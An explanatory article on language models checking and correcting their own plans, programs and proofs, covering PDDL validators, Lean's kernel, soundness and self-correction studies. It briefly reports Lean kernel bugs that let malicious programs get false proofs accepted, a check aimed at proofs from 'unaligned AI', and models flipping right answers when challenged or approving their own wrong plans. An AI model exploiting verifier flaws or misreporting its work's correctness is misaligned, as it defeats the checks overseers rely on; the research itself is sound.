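# How well language models verify and correct their own plans, code and formalizations

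## What it means to check a formal output

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write computer programs, plans for robots, mathematical proofs, and descriptions of machines precise enough for other software to reason about. These are formal outputs, texts in a language with exact rules, so a computer can determine whether the text obeys them. People often have the same models check their own outputs. A programmer asks a model for a function and then asks it to check the function for bugs, or a software agent drafts a plan, criticises it and drafts another. How much anyone can trust such a check depends a good deal on what "check" means.

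### Formal outputs and the programs that check them

Plans are the simplest case. Planning researchers write their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL problem starts from a domain, which lists the kinds of fact that can hold (a block is on the table, a truck is in a city) and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are facts it adds or removes. The problem then adds an initial state and a goal. A domain is therefore a small formal world model, meaning a formal description of how part of the world behaves that we can use to check plans or whole systems. *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write PDDL domains from natural-language descriptions, calls this a "symbolic world model".

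The usual program for checking plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (*VAL*, 2004) built it for an international planning competition, where they used it to check several thousand plans. VAL takes a domain, an initial state, a goal and a plan, and reports whether the plan is valid, meaning that each action can be carried out when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal.

Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a machine can check, handles proofs in a similar way. The user states a theorem and builds a proof, mostly with tactics, which are small programs that assemble pieces of the argument. The tactics have to produce a complete proof term, which a compact program called the kernel checks against the rules of Lean's logic. According to The Lean Language Reference, the system's manual, the kernel does nothing else. A buggy tactic can therefore prevent the user from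 completing a proof, but it should not cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

Verifiers such as Dafny check a program against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do (return the largest number in a list, say), which the programmer writes beside the code. Dafny translates the code and specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove that every possible run meets the specification, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The solver sometimes fails to find a proof even though the program is correct.

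### Soundness, completeness and the two error rates

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks its formal rules, and complete if it never rejects one that obeys them. Dafny aims for soundness and gives up completeness. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, defined the meaning of a large fragment of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean. They then proved that their checker reports success if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. They had reason to do this because VAL, an existing plan validator, had bugs. It could confuse the fact P(OA, OB) with P(O, AOB), apparently because the names run together into the same string, and so accept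 a wrong plan. It also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions. The standard competition problems had exposed neither bug.

Lean's kernel has had such trouble too. Two releases in July 2026 each fixed a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one of the bugs with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The other worked even against the manual's strictest procedure, which rebuilds a suspect proof in isolation and can replay it through an independent second checker, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Lean has several such checkers, including the one in Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), which is written in Lean itself, can check all of Lean's mathematics library, and runs 20 to 50% slower than the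 original. So a checker with a sound design is itself sound only as far as its code matches that design. This distinction hardly matters for puzzles with a handful of blocks, but it might when a capable system is attacking the checker.

A language model used as a checker doesn't guarantee that the outputs it accepts are correct or that those it rejects are wrong, so its error rates have to be measured. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Most papers call these the false positive and false negative rates. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If 80 of 100 outputs are wrong, a checker that rejects all 100 is 80% accurate but useless, because it also rejects every correct output.

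The false acceptance rate matters most in a generate-and-test loop, a procedure in which a model proposes outputs until a checker accepts one. Let q be the share of proposals that are correct, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. If each attempt is independent of the last, the chance that the accepted output is wrong is

(1 − q)a / [(1 − q)a + q(1 − r)].

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong proposals (a) and rejects 10% of right ones (r). If the model gets 40% of its proposals right, a quarter of the answers the loop accepts are wrong. On a harder task, where only 5% of proposals are right, about 81% of accepted answers are wrong. With a sound verifier, a is zero, so no accepted answer is wrong, however poor the proposals are. False rejections then only lead to extra attempts, at least until patience or budget runs out.

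### A plan checked by hand

Blocksworld is a toy domain that planning researchers have used for decades. A robot hand, which holds one block at a time, can pick up a block from a table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. In the version printed in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of how well GPT-4 and other models plan, the action "pick-up" has three preconditions: the block is clear (nothing sits on it), the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. After the action, the hand holds the block and all three preconditions are false.

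To check a plan, the checker keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. At each action, it looks up the action's preconditions in the list. If any is missing, the plan fails at that action. Otherwise, the checker removes the facts that the action makes false, adds the ones it makes true, and moves on to the next action.

Suppose a red block and a blue block are on the table with nothing on top of either, the hand is empty, and the goal is to put the red block on the blue one. The plan has two steps.

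| Action | Preconditions to look up | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | red on table, blue on table, red clear, blue clear, hand empty |
| pick up red | red clear, red on table, hand empty: all present | holding red, blue on table, blue clear |
| stack red on blue | holding red, blue clear: both present | red on blue, red clear, blue on table, hand empty |

The last list contains "red on blue", so the plan is valid. If the goal is instead to hold both blocks at once, the checker correctly rejects the plan "pick up red, pick up blue". The first step works as before, but the second needs an empty hand, and the second row of the table does not list that fact.

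If the empty-hand condition is deleted from "pick-up" and nothing else changes, the domain is still correct PDDL. A person or model writing a domain can easily forget this condition. The sample Blocksworld description in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), a study of generating planning domains, includes the rule that a robot holding a block cannot pick up another, but the writer still has to put that rule into the code. When the same plan is run on the damaged domain, "Pick up red" succeeds. "Pick up blue" also succeeds, because it now requires only that blue is clear and on the table, both of which are true. The final list reads "holding red, holding blue", which satisfies the goal, so the validator accepts the plan. A sound validator may accept it because the plan breaks no rule of the damaged domain, and a validator that is also complete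 must accept it.

A third step, "put down blue", adds "hand empty" to the list, because putting a block down makes the hand empty. The list then contains both "holding red" and "hand empty", which the rules don't forbid.

An error in the formalization can also make the validator reject a plan that works. If the writer forgets to specify that putting a block down empties the hand, the validator will reject a plan that moves one block to the table and later lifts another, because lifting requires an empty hand. A real robot arm could carry out that plan.

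The validator has made no mistake in any of these cases. It checks whether a plan obeys the formal model, and no rule of PDDL determines whether that model is right about the world. Its false acceptance rate is still zero when measured against the rules, but it has accepted a plan that is wrong for a real gripper that holds only one block. Howey and colleagues recognized this limit in their own tool, writing that a proof of a planner's soundness holds relative to the proof's formulation of the semantics.

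The same distinction applies to the other tools. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem's statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks, the last of which is meant for proofs from hostile sources, including "unaligned AI". Even that check leaves some assumptions in place, one of which is that the statement itself contains no error. In Dafny, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order.

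A machine can also check the model against the world, but only in part. A program could check whether any reachable state has the hand both empty and full, and in the damaged domain it would find one. But someone has to think of that check, and the rule that a hand is never both is one more formal claim about the world. Abdulaziz and Lammich similarly proved theorems about their definitions of PDDL as sanity checks, and they concede that people can vet the statements of those theorems only by reading them. Sanity checks catch errors, but they do not amount to a sound verifier, because soundness is relative to a fixed set of rules, and here the rules are in doubt.

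### Why checking might be easier than producing

Checking an answer is commonly assumed to be easier than finding one. A finished crossword, for example, is quicker to check than to solve. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) attributes optimism about self-critique largely to this assumption, which it traces to computational complexity, the theory of how much work problems take. In self-critique, a model judges its own output and says what is wrong with it.

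A problem belongs to the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a certificate that a program can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Graph colouring, one of the tasks in the experiments, is a standard example. Given points joined by lines, the task is to assign each point one of a few colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With 20 points and three colours there are about 3.5 billion possible assignments. A program can check one by going through the lines once, and there are at most 54 lines if the graph can be drawn without crossings. Many problems in NP are easy to solve, but no fast general method for graph colouring is known. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, which is the P versus NP question.

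A plan can likewise be easier to check than to find. Checking a Blocksworld plan that unstacks a block, puts it down, picks up another and stacks it takes nine lookups, but finding that plan may require a search.

This may not help a language model, because complexity theory counts the steps of a procedure that is actually run, and a model asked "is this plan valid?" need not run one. It produces a likely continuation of the text. Stechly and colleagues argue that models do something closer to approximate retrieval, recalling and adapting patterns from their training text, so the complexity of a task should be largely irrelevant to how well they do it. On this view, how easily a model can check something depends on how much similar checking its training text contained.

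*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* includes two transcripts in which the prompt told GPT-4 to write out the state before each action and confirm the preconditions, in effect checking its plan as it wrote it. On a four-block problem, GPT-4 tracked the state correctly and produced a correct six-step plan. Matching up the facts shows that the second problem was identical but used other names, such as "attack" for picking up and "planet" for being on the table. GPT-4 began by attacking object d and wrote that "planet object d" held in the current state, although that fact was not in the state it had just copied out. In Blocksworld terms, it picked up from the table a block that was sitting on another block. A few steps later it declared the plan valid. One pair of transcripts is little evidence of how often this happens, but the two problems are equally complex, and the check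 that failed only required searching through seven items.

Even a model that carries out the procedure needs to be very reliable at it, because a check that takes few steps can still often go wrong. If each lookup is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the model checks a four-step plan with nine lookups without error 91% of the time. For a forty-step plan built the same way, which needs ninety lookups, the figure drops to about 40%.

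The retrieval argument is explicitly conditional, since under it complexity is irrelevant to the extent that the model is retrieving. A model trained to write out each lookup almost without error would regain most of the advantage predicted in theory. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the claim that checking is easier than producing needs testing for each model and task. Early evidence went against this claim. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found that when GPT-4 judged Blocksworld plans it had produced, it passed most of the wrong ones.

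Such tests are possible because VAL, or a loop over the edges of a graph, can supply the correct verdict for comparison. No such program exists for detecting a missing precondition in a planning domain, and the argument from NP does not apply there because it assumes that a quick, correct check exists.

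## Intrinsic self-correction, or whether a second look improves the answer

When no program can check an answer, the easiest check is to ask the model to look at it again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model revises its own answer without outside feedback such as human marking, program execution or search results. They also asked why a model that can correct an answer didn't give the correct one in the first place.

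Most experiments on intrinsic self-correction use school arithmetic and general-knowledge questions rather than plans or programs. Questions with one short answer are easy to mark, including when a model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

### Answer, review, answer again

Huang and colleagues used a sequence of three prompts from earlier work. They first asked the model the question, then told it to "review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then told it to improve the answer based on the problems it found. One round takes three calls to the model. A second round repeats the review and the new answer, for a total of five.

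Asking a model to review its own answer can correct a mistake or introduce one. In one problem from GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of her guests won't turn up. She invites 16 people, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 removed a quarter of the guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absentees twice, and answered $18. After the review it gave the right answer, $24, but its explanation of the mistake was muddled and rejected the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem states. On another problem, GPT-3.5 had correctly calculated the cost of a month of yogurt as $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported one and changed to a wrong answer.

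Across whole tests, the models spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, the researchers used the true answers to decide when to stop revising.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping by true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
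| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not run |

The GPT-4 rows use 200 questions per test. On GSM8K, GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and finished with 178. GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, probably because the wrong options often look somewhat relevant to the question. A model told to find a problem with its answer can always find some argument for one of these options.

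None of the wordings Huang and colleagues tried for the review raised accuracy, but some barely lowered it. When they told GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, only to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200.

### Where the earlier gains came from

Earlier, Kim and colleagues had reported that self-correction raised accuracy by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues reproduced similar gains and traced them to oracle labels, the true answers in the last column of the table. The experimenters used these labels to stop the loop whenever the model's answer was already right. Accuracy cannot fall under this rule, because the model never gets to change a right answer. The rule also requires knowing the true answers in advance, in which case the model isn't needed.

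Random guessing would also raise accuracy under this rule. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong, and each question has five options. If it had replaced each wrong answer with one of the other four options at random, and done so again if that was also wrong, it would have found the right option in about 44% of those cases. Its accuracy would then have been about 86%. The reported figure is 89.7%, so guessing could account for about 10 or 11 of the 14 points gained.

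Another fault was comparing methods that use different numbers of samples. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues reran a published debate set-up with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and two rounds of debate, which take nine responses, raised this to 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Much of the gain that seemed to come from criticism therefore came from having more answers to choose from, and the vote made better use of them.

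Some researchers had also started from weak first prompts. In one task, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not make clear that the passage had to include them all. The feedback prompt mentioned missing concepts, so revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1% in Huang and colleagues' replication. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first response covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

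In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who claim a model improves its own answers should compare its revision with the best first answer they could have obtained using the same information. If the model can use a search engine when revising, it should also have one for its first attempt. Researchers may fairly reserve a tool that runs code for the revision, because it has nothing to run until the model has written a program.

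### The break-even condition

Stopping by the true answers hides the main cost of revision, which is that the model spoils answers that were right. Let a be the share of first answers that are right (in the formula for the generate-and-test loop, the same letter stood for the false acceptance rate). Let f be the share of right answers that revision spoils, and g the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after revision is

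a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

This is greater than a only if (1 − a)g is greater than af, or in other words if

g/f > a/(1 − a).

If a model's first answers are 50% accurate, revision raises accuracy when it fixes a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. At 75%, the share fixed must be more than three times the share spoiled, at 90% more than nine times, and at 95.5%, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, more than about 21 times. At that level, revision that spoils 5% of right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

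Self-correction is therefore more likely to lower accuracy on an easy benchmark, and a fall on GSM8K does not by itself show that a model reviews badly. Suppose a reviewer changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of wrong ones. It lowers accuracy by about 4 points when 95.5% of first answers are right, and raises it by 12.5 points when only 30% are. Real reviewers won't keep the same f and g across tests, since harder questions are presumably harder to review. That is one reason for every experiment to report both numbers instead of only the net change.

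Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how often models changed right and wrong answers. They asked ten models classification questions, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy dropped by 17 points on average. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the second look carried some information, but too little to prevent the drop. GPT-4 was about 3 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one (30.3% against 10.4%). Because its initial accuracy was 88.4%, it needed to be at least 7.6 times as likely to avoid losing accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

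Several of the challenges went further than a neutral request. The average drop was 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" and 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" Only the plain question comes close to intrinsic self-correction, because a user who disagrees is giving feedback, even if it is bad.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct itself, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. A net change in accuracy combines these abilities, but *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separates them. Its dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, and closing brackets in the right order. People marked the first wrong step in four of the puzzles, and a program did most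 of the marking in the fifth. The human markers agreed with each other almost perfectly. The errors were not subtle. In one solution, a step that merges two sorted lists drops the word "hypochlorite".

The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best overall, named the first wrong step (or correctly reported that there was none) 52.9% of the time. More laborious checking did not reliably help. When Tyen and colleagues had models reason about each step separately, the models raised more false alarms on correct solutions, perhaps because each extra question is another chance to find fault. GPT-4 was checking another model's work, so its score doesn't show whether models are worse at spotting their own errors. PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, never scored above 25% overall.

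PaLM 2 could, however, repair some of its wrong answers when it was told where the first error was. Tyen and colleagues had it rewrite that step until the result was different, then continue from there. It repaired between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers this way, depending on the puzzle, compared with between 5% and 22% when it restarted from a randomly chosen step.

Even when the model is told where its error is, revision raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. On the object-tracking puzzles, it repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that at these rates a first accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one of 99% would drop to 92.8%. The break-even point is a first accuracy of about 87%. Revision can spoil right answers even with perfect information about errors because some solutions reach the right answer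 through a faulty step, and the procedure reopens them. A model that is right 99% of the time probably reaches right answers through faulty steps less often than PaLM 2 did on these puzzles, so the 92.8% estimate is likely too low. The 6.7% figure also comes from just 45 right answers, three of which went wrong.

Models still have difficulty locating errors. In the experiments of *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), they had trouble finding the error in a student's solution even when they were also given a correct solution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly explain this in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. A checker that reads forward tests whether each step follows from the previous ones and stops at the first that doesn't, but the mistake may lie in an earlier step that looked reasonable at the time. For example, a solution might define x loosely as "the price", meaning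 the price of a pair of socks, and the problem may only become apparent several lines later, when x is used as the price of one sock. Restarting from that later line leaves the loose definition in place. Their method also tests whether each step can support the next one, then considers the earlier steps as possible sources of the error. They report consistent improvements over other checking methods.

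Kamoi and colleagues also concluded in their survey that feedback is the bottleneck. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct its best first answers on general tasks. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or when researchers had trained them for it on large amounts of data. It also worked on a few unusually favourable tasks, such as questions whose answers split into parts that the model can check one at a time.

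A model could apply this last kind of checking to a planning domain by going through its preconditions one by one, but it could still overlook a precondition that had been left out. In the damaged Blocksworld domain, it could approve every listed precondition without noticing that the empty-hand condition is missing.

### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

The core of the main reply to Huang and colleagues is that "Find problems with your answer" is a leading instruction. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about where to find a snake in tall grass. The model correctly chose "field". When told to find problems, it noted that snakes also live in forests, and when then told to improve its answer, it switched to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify the answer and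 explain the verdict, it stayed with "field".

Liu and colleagues argued that self-correction works when prompts are neutral and the temperature is zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Under the new conditions, average accuracy over six tests rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points for all four main models, and Liu and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant.

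They also published counts of spoiled and repaired answers, so it is possible to see how the gains came about.

| Model and test | Review prompt | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | "find problems" | 14 of 189 | 4 of 11 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | neutral | 2 of 189 | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | "find problems" | 9 of 1,024 | 17 of 295 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | neutral | 0 of 1,024 | 4 of 295 |
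| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | "find problems" | 149 of 927 | 32 of 294 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | neutral | 11 of 927 | 12 of 294 |

The neutral prompt clearly prevents damage. With it, GPT-4 spoiled about 1% of its right answers on GSM8K instead of 7%, and the ratio of its repair rate to its spoiling rate was about 26, above the break-even value of 17. But the net gain was one question in 200. Liu and colleagues say that GPT-4's answers vary a great deal from run to run even at a temperature of zero, so a gain of one question is very weak evidence that the prompt improves accuracy.

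The neutral prompt rarely leads the model to find errors. GPT-3.5 left 283 of its 295 wrong GSM8K answers unchanged, much as GPT-4 approved most of its own wrong Blocksworld plans in the experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues. The supposedly harmful prompt did slightly better on this test, with a net gain of eight questions against four for the neutral prompt. A model that approves nearly all its answers will spoil very few correct ones, which is enough to avoid a net loss on a test where most first answers are right.

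The evidence on temperature is also weak. On 200 CommonSenseQA questions at a temperature of zero, GPT-4 went from 81% to 84.5% after review, the largest gain in that experiment. At a temperature of 0.3, it scored 86.5% both before and after review. The gain at zero may only have made up for less accurate first answers. Laban and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely word, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, and accuracy still fell.

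Some of the gains in the reply are large. Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, rose from an average of 73.7% to 85.4% over three tests with the neutral prompt, and even the "find problems" prompt lifted it to 82.8%. Oddly, the much smaller 3B version scored 80.6% on its first answers, which suggests that something had held down the larger model's first attempts. The improvements are real, but they seem to come from the kind of weak starting point that Huang and colleagues had complained about.

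Liu and colleagues also suggest why a model would need a second attempt. They suppose that a model sometimes slips and gives an answer that doesn't reflect what it knows. They prove that such slips lower accuracy if they replace the answer with another option at random and the model does better than chance. This is a special case of the break-even condition. If random slips change a share h of answers to questions with k options, then f is h and g is h/(k − 1), and the change helps only when first accuracy is below 1/k. The proof shows that first answers can be less accurate than the model could achieve, but not that a review recovers the lost accuracy, because the model can also slip while reviewing. They also argue that the review gives the model more reasoning to draw on before its final answer, like asking it to think step by step. That seems plausible, but it makes the second look a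 way of thinking for longer, which should be compared with other uses of the same three calls, such as a majority vote. Their main results compare the revised answer only with the first one.

### More checking in 2026

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) revisits self-correction with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and six tests in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model writes its reasoning in separate steps, then judges whether its answer is right. If it judges the answer wrong, it names the first step it considers wrong, goes back to just before that step and reasons anew from there. It then repeats the process.

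Writing in separate steps made errors easier to locate. The models went back to a point before the first error in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when they had written ordinary continuous reasoning. Restarts from error-free reasoning were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer. So the earlier finding that models cannot locate reasoning errors depended partly on the format of the reasoning. The measurement is somewhat uncertain because Samanta and colleagues took the true error location from three stronger models, which agreed unanimously only 51% of the time.

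This method brought gains of 20–40% when the loop used the true answers to choose which solutions to reopen, but the gains disappeared when the models had to judge for themselves. Over successive rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but also failed more often to recognise right ones, so right answers stayed in the loop and could be changed to wrong ones at each pass. Some of this is probably a selection effect, because the model has already repeatedly rejected any answer that remains after several rounds.

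Samanta and colleagues asked for nine verdicts each time instead of one. The table converts their results to false acceptance and false rejection rates. Revision raises accuracy only if the accuracy of the first answers is below the break-even figure in the last column.

| When the loop reopens an answer | False acceptance | False rejection | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even first accuracy |
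|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, "wrong" | 31.7% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine says "wrong" | 5.4% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of nine say "wrong" | 29.8% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine say "wrong" | 65.3% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

No rule had a break-even point above 37%, so with any of them, self-correction would help only on tests where the model initially gets most questions wrong.

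The majority vote accepted 70% of right answers. If the nine verdicts erred independently and each was right about 67% of the time, the vote would have accepted about 86%. The figures pool many models and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model asked repeatedly about the same answer tends to make the same misjudgement. Voting on answers helped in the debate experiment because different attempts failed in different ways, but verdicts seem to vary much less.

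Samanta and colleagues did get an improvement by keeping a revision only when the model had accepted it, and otherwise restoring the first answer. They did this because the effect of revision depended on how the run ended. When the model accepted its answer, revision had broken 2.5% of answers and fixed 6.4%. When the model judged the answer wrong but could not find a wrong step, revision had broken 51.3% and fixed 2.0%. When the model used up all its attempts, revision had broken 77.4%. With this safeguard, the system fixed more answers than it broke, and it beat two earlier self-correction methods on every model except the smallest. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether the method truly corrects errors or mostly benefits from trying again, and they did not test it on any frontier model.

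## Self-critique and sound verification in planning

The program VAL can judge any plan for any PDDL problem, whereas no program can mark a school word problem without the answer key. Researchers can run the same loop once with the model as checker and once with VAL, and the gap between the two scores measures how much worse the loop does when it relies on the model. A group at Arizona State University concluded from such comparisons in 2023 and 2024 that language models cannot check plans. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a model checking its own plans did almost as well as the same model with VAL as its checker. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the models did rather different things when told to check.

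### GPT-4 as planner and checker

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 at temperature zero on 100 random Blocksworld problems. One prompt gave GPT-4 the rules in English, a solved example and the problem. Another prompt gave it the rules, the problem and its plan, and asked it to verify the plan and explain any fault. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, it received its own explanation as feedback and wrote a new plan, for at most 15 rounds. In a second version of the loop, VAL checked the plans and supplied the feedback. VAL also graded the final plan of each run in both versions.

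| Set-up | Problems solved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One try, no checking | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 checks | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| VAL checks | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

GPT-4 solved 15 more problems when it critiqued its own plans than when it had a single try, though Valmeekam and colleagues point out that some of this gain may come from the extra attempts. When the plan verifier VAL checked the plans instead, GPT-4 solved 48 more problems than with a single try, and it needed only slightly more rounds than with self-critique.

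The self-critique loop failed mostly by accepting bad plans. Of its 100 final plans, 45 were wrong, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those (84%). GPT-4 rejected only one of the 55 correct plans. About 41% of the 92 plans it approved were wrong.

The 84% covers only the plans at which the loop stopped, so it is not the chance that GPT-4 accepts a wrong plan. A wrong plan that GPT-4 approves ends the loop and is counted, while one it rejects is counted only if it comes in the fifteenth round. Suppose GPT-4 catches 88% of wrong plans and is given a problem it cannot solve, so that every plan it writes is wrong. It would reject 15 plans in a row about 15% of the time (0.88<sup>15</sup>). The loop would therefore end with an approved wrong plan about 85% of the time, even though GPT-4 misses only 12% of wrong plans.

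The round counts imply that GPT-4 accepted between 13% and 84% of its wrong plans. An average of 3.48 rounds means that it wrote about 348 plans. At least 55 were right, so at most 293 were wrong, and the 38 wrong plans it accepted were at least 13% of all its wrong plans. Narrowing the range would require checking whether the plans it rejected along the way were correct.

### Verifier, critic and user of criticism

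Stechly and colleagues made that measurement directly and added other kinds of problems. They also separated the three jobs a model does in a self-critique loop after its first guess. As verifier, it decides whether the answer is right; as critic, it explains what is wrong; and then it uses that criticism to write a better answer. A program can take over the first two jobs, which shows how much each contributes.

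GPT-4 attempted 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring used small random graphs. The other two domains were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The sound verifiers were a calculator for the Game of 24, a program that checks each edge of the graph for graph colouring, and VAL for the two Blocksworld domains. The loops with feedback ran for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

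| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks and criticises | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program lists all errors | not run | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Same prompt again, up to 15 tries, program picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
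| Same prompt again, up to 25 tries, program picks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered the score in every domain except Blocksworld. To find out why, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge correct answers, correct answers with one error introduced, random answers and answers GPT-4 had written.

| Domain | False acceptance | False rejection |
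|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution it checked. Its accuracy on colourings was 72.4%, below the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every one. Such a checker is harmful in a loop, because when GPT-4 happened to produce a correct colouring, it usually rejected it, wrote a different one and ran out of rounds on a wrong answer. As a result, the number of problems solved fell from 16 to 2.

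The Blocksworld figures are less certain. The counts behind the two error rates imply an accuracy of 82.4%, but the published accuracy is 71.8%. A breakdown in the appendix also lists 49 false acceptances, while the main table lists 64. The false acceptance rate is probably near 14% or 19%, but these numbers are not enough to determine which.

GPT-4 was worse at explaining what was wrong with an answer than at judging whether it was correct. Of 40 of its own plans that contained an impossible action, it rejected 25, but it never correctly named the first failing action and its missing preconditions. In graph colouring, it typically claimed that a line joined two points of the same colour when none did. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong. Such feedback can mislead the model on its next attempt even when the verdict is correct.

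Stechly and colleagues report that, in three domains, accurate feedback telling GPT-4 why it was wrong made very little difference compared with telling it only that it was wrong. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Valmeekam and colleagues had also found a gap there, 74% against 86% on 50 problems. A failed Blocksworld plan may often need only one repair, so it helps to know where the error is.

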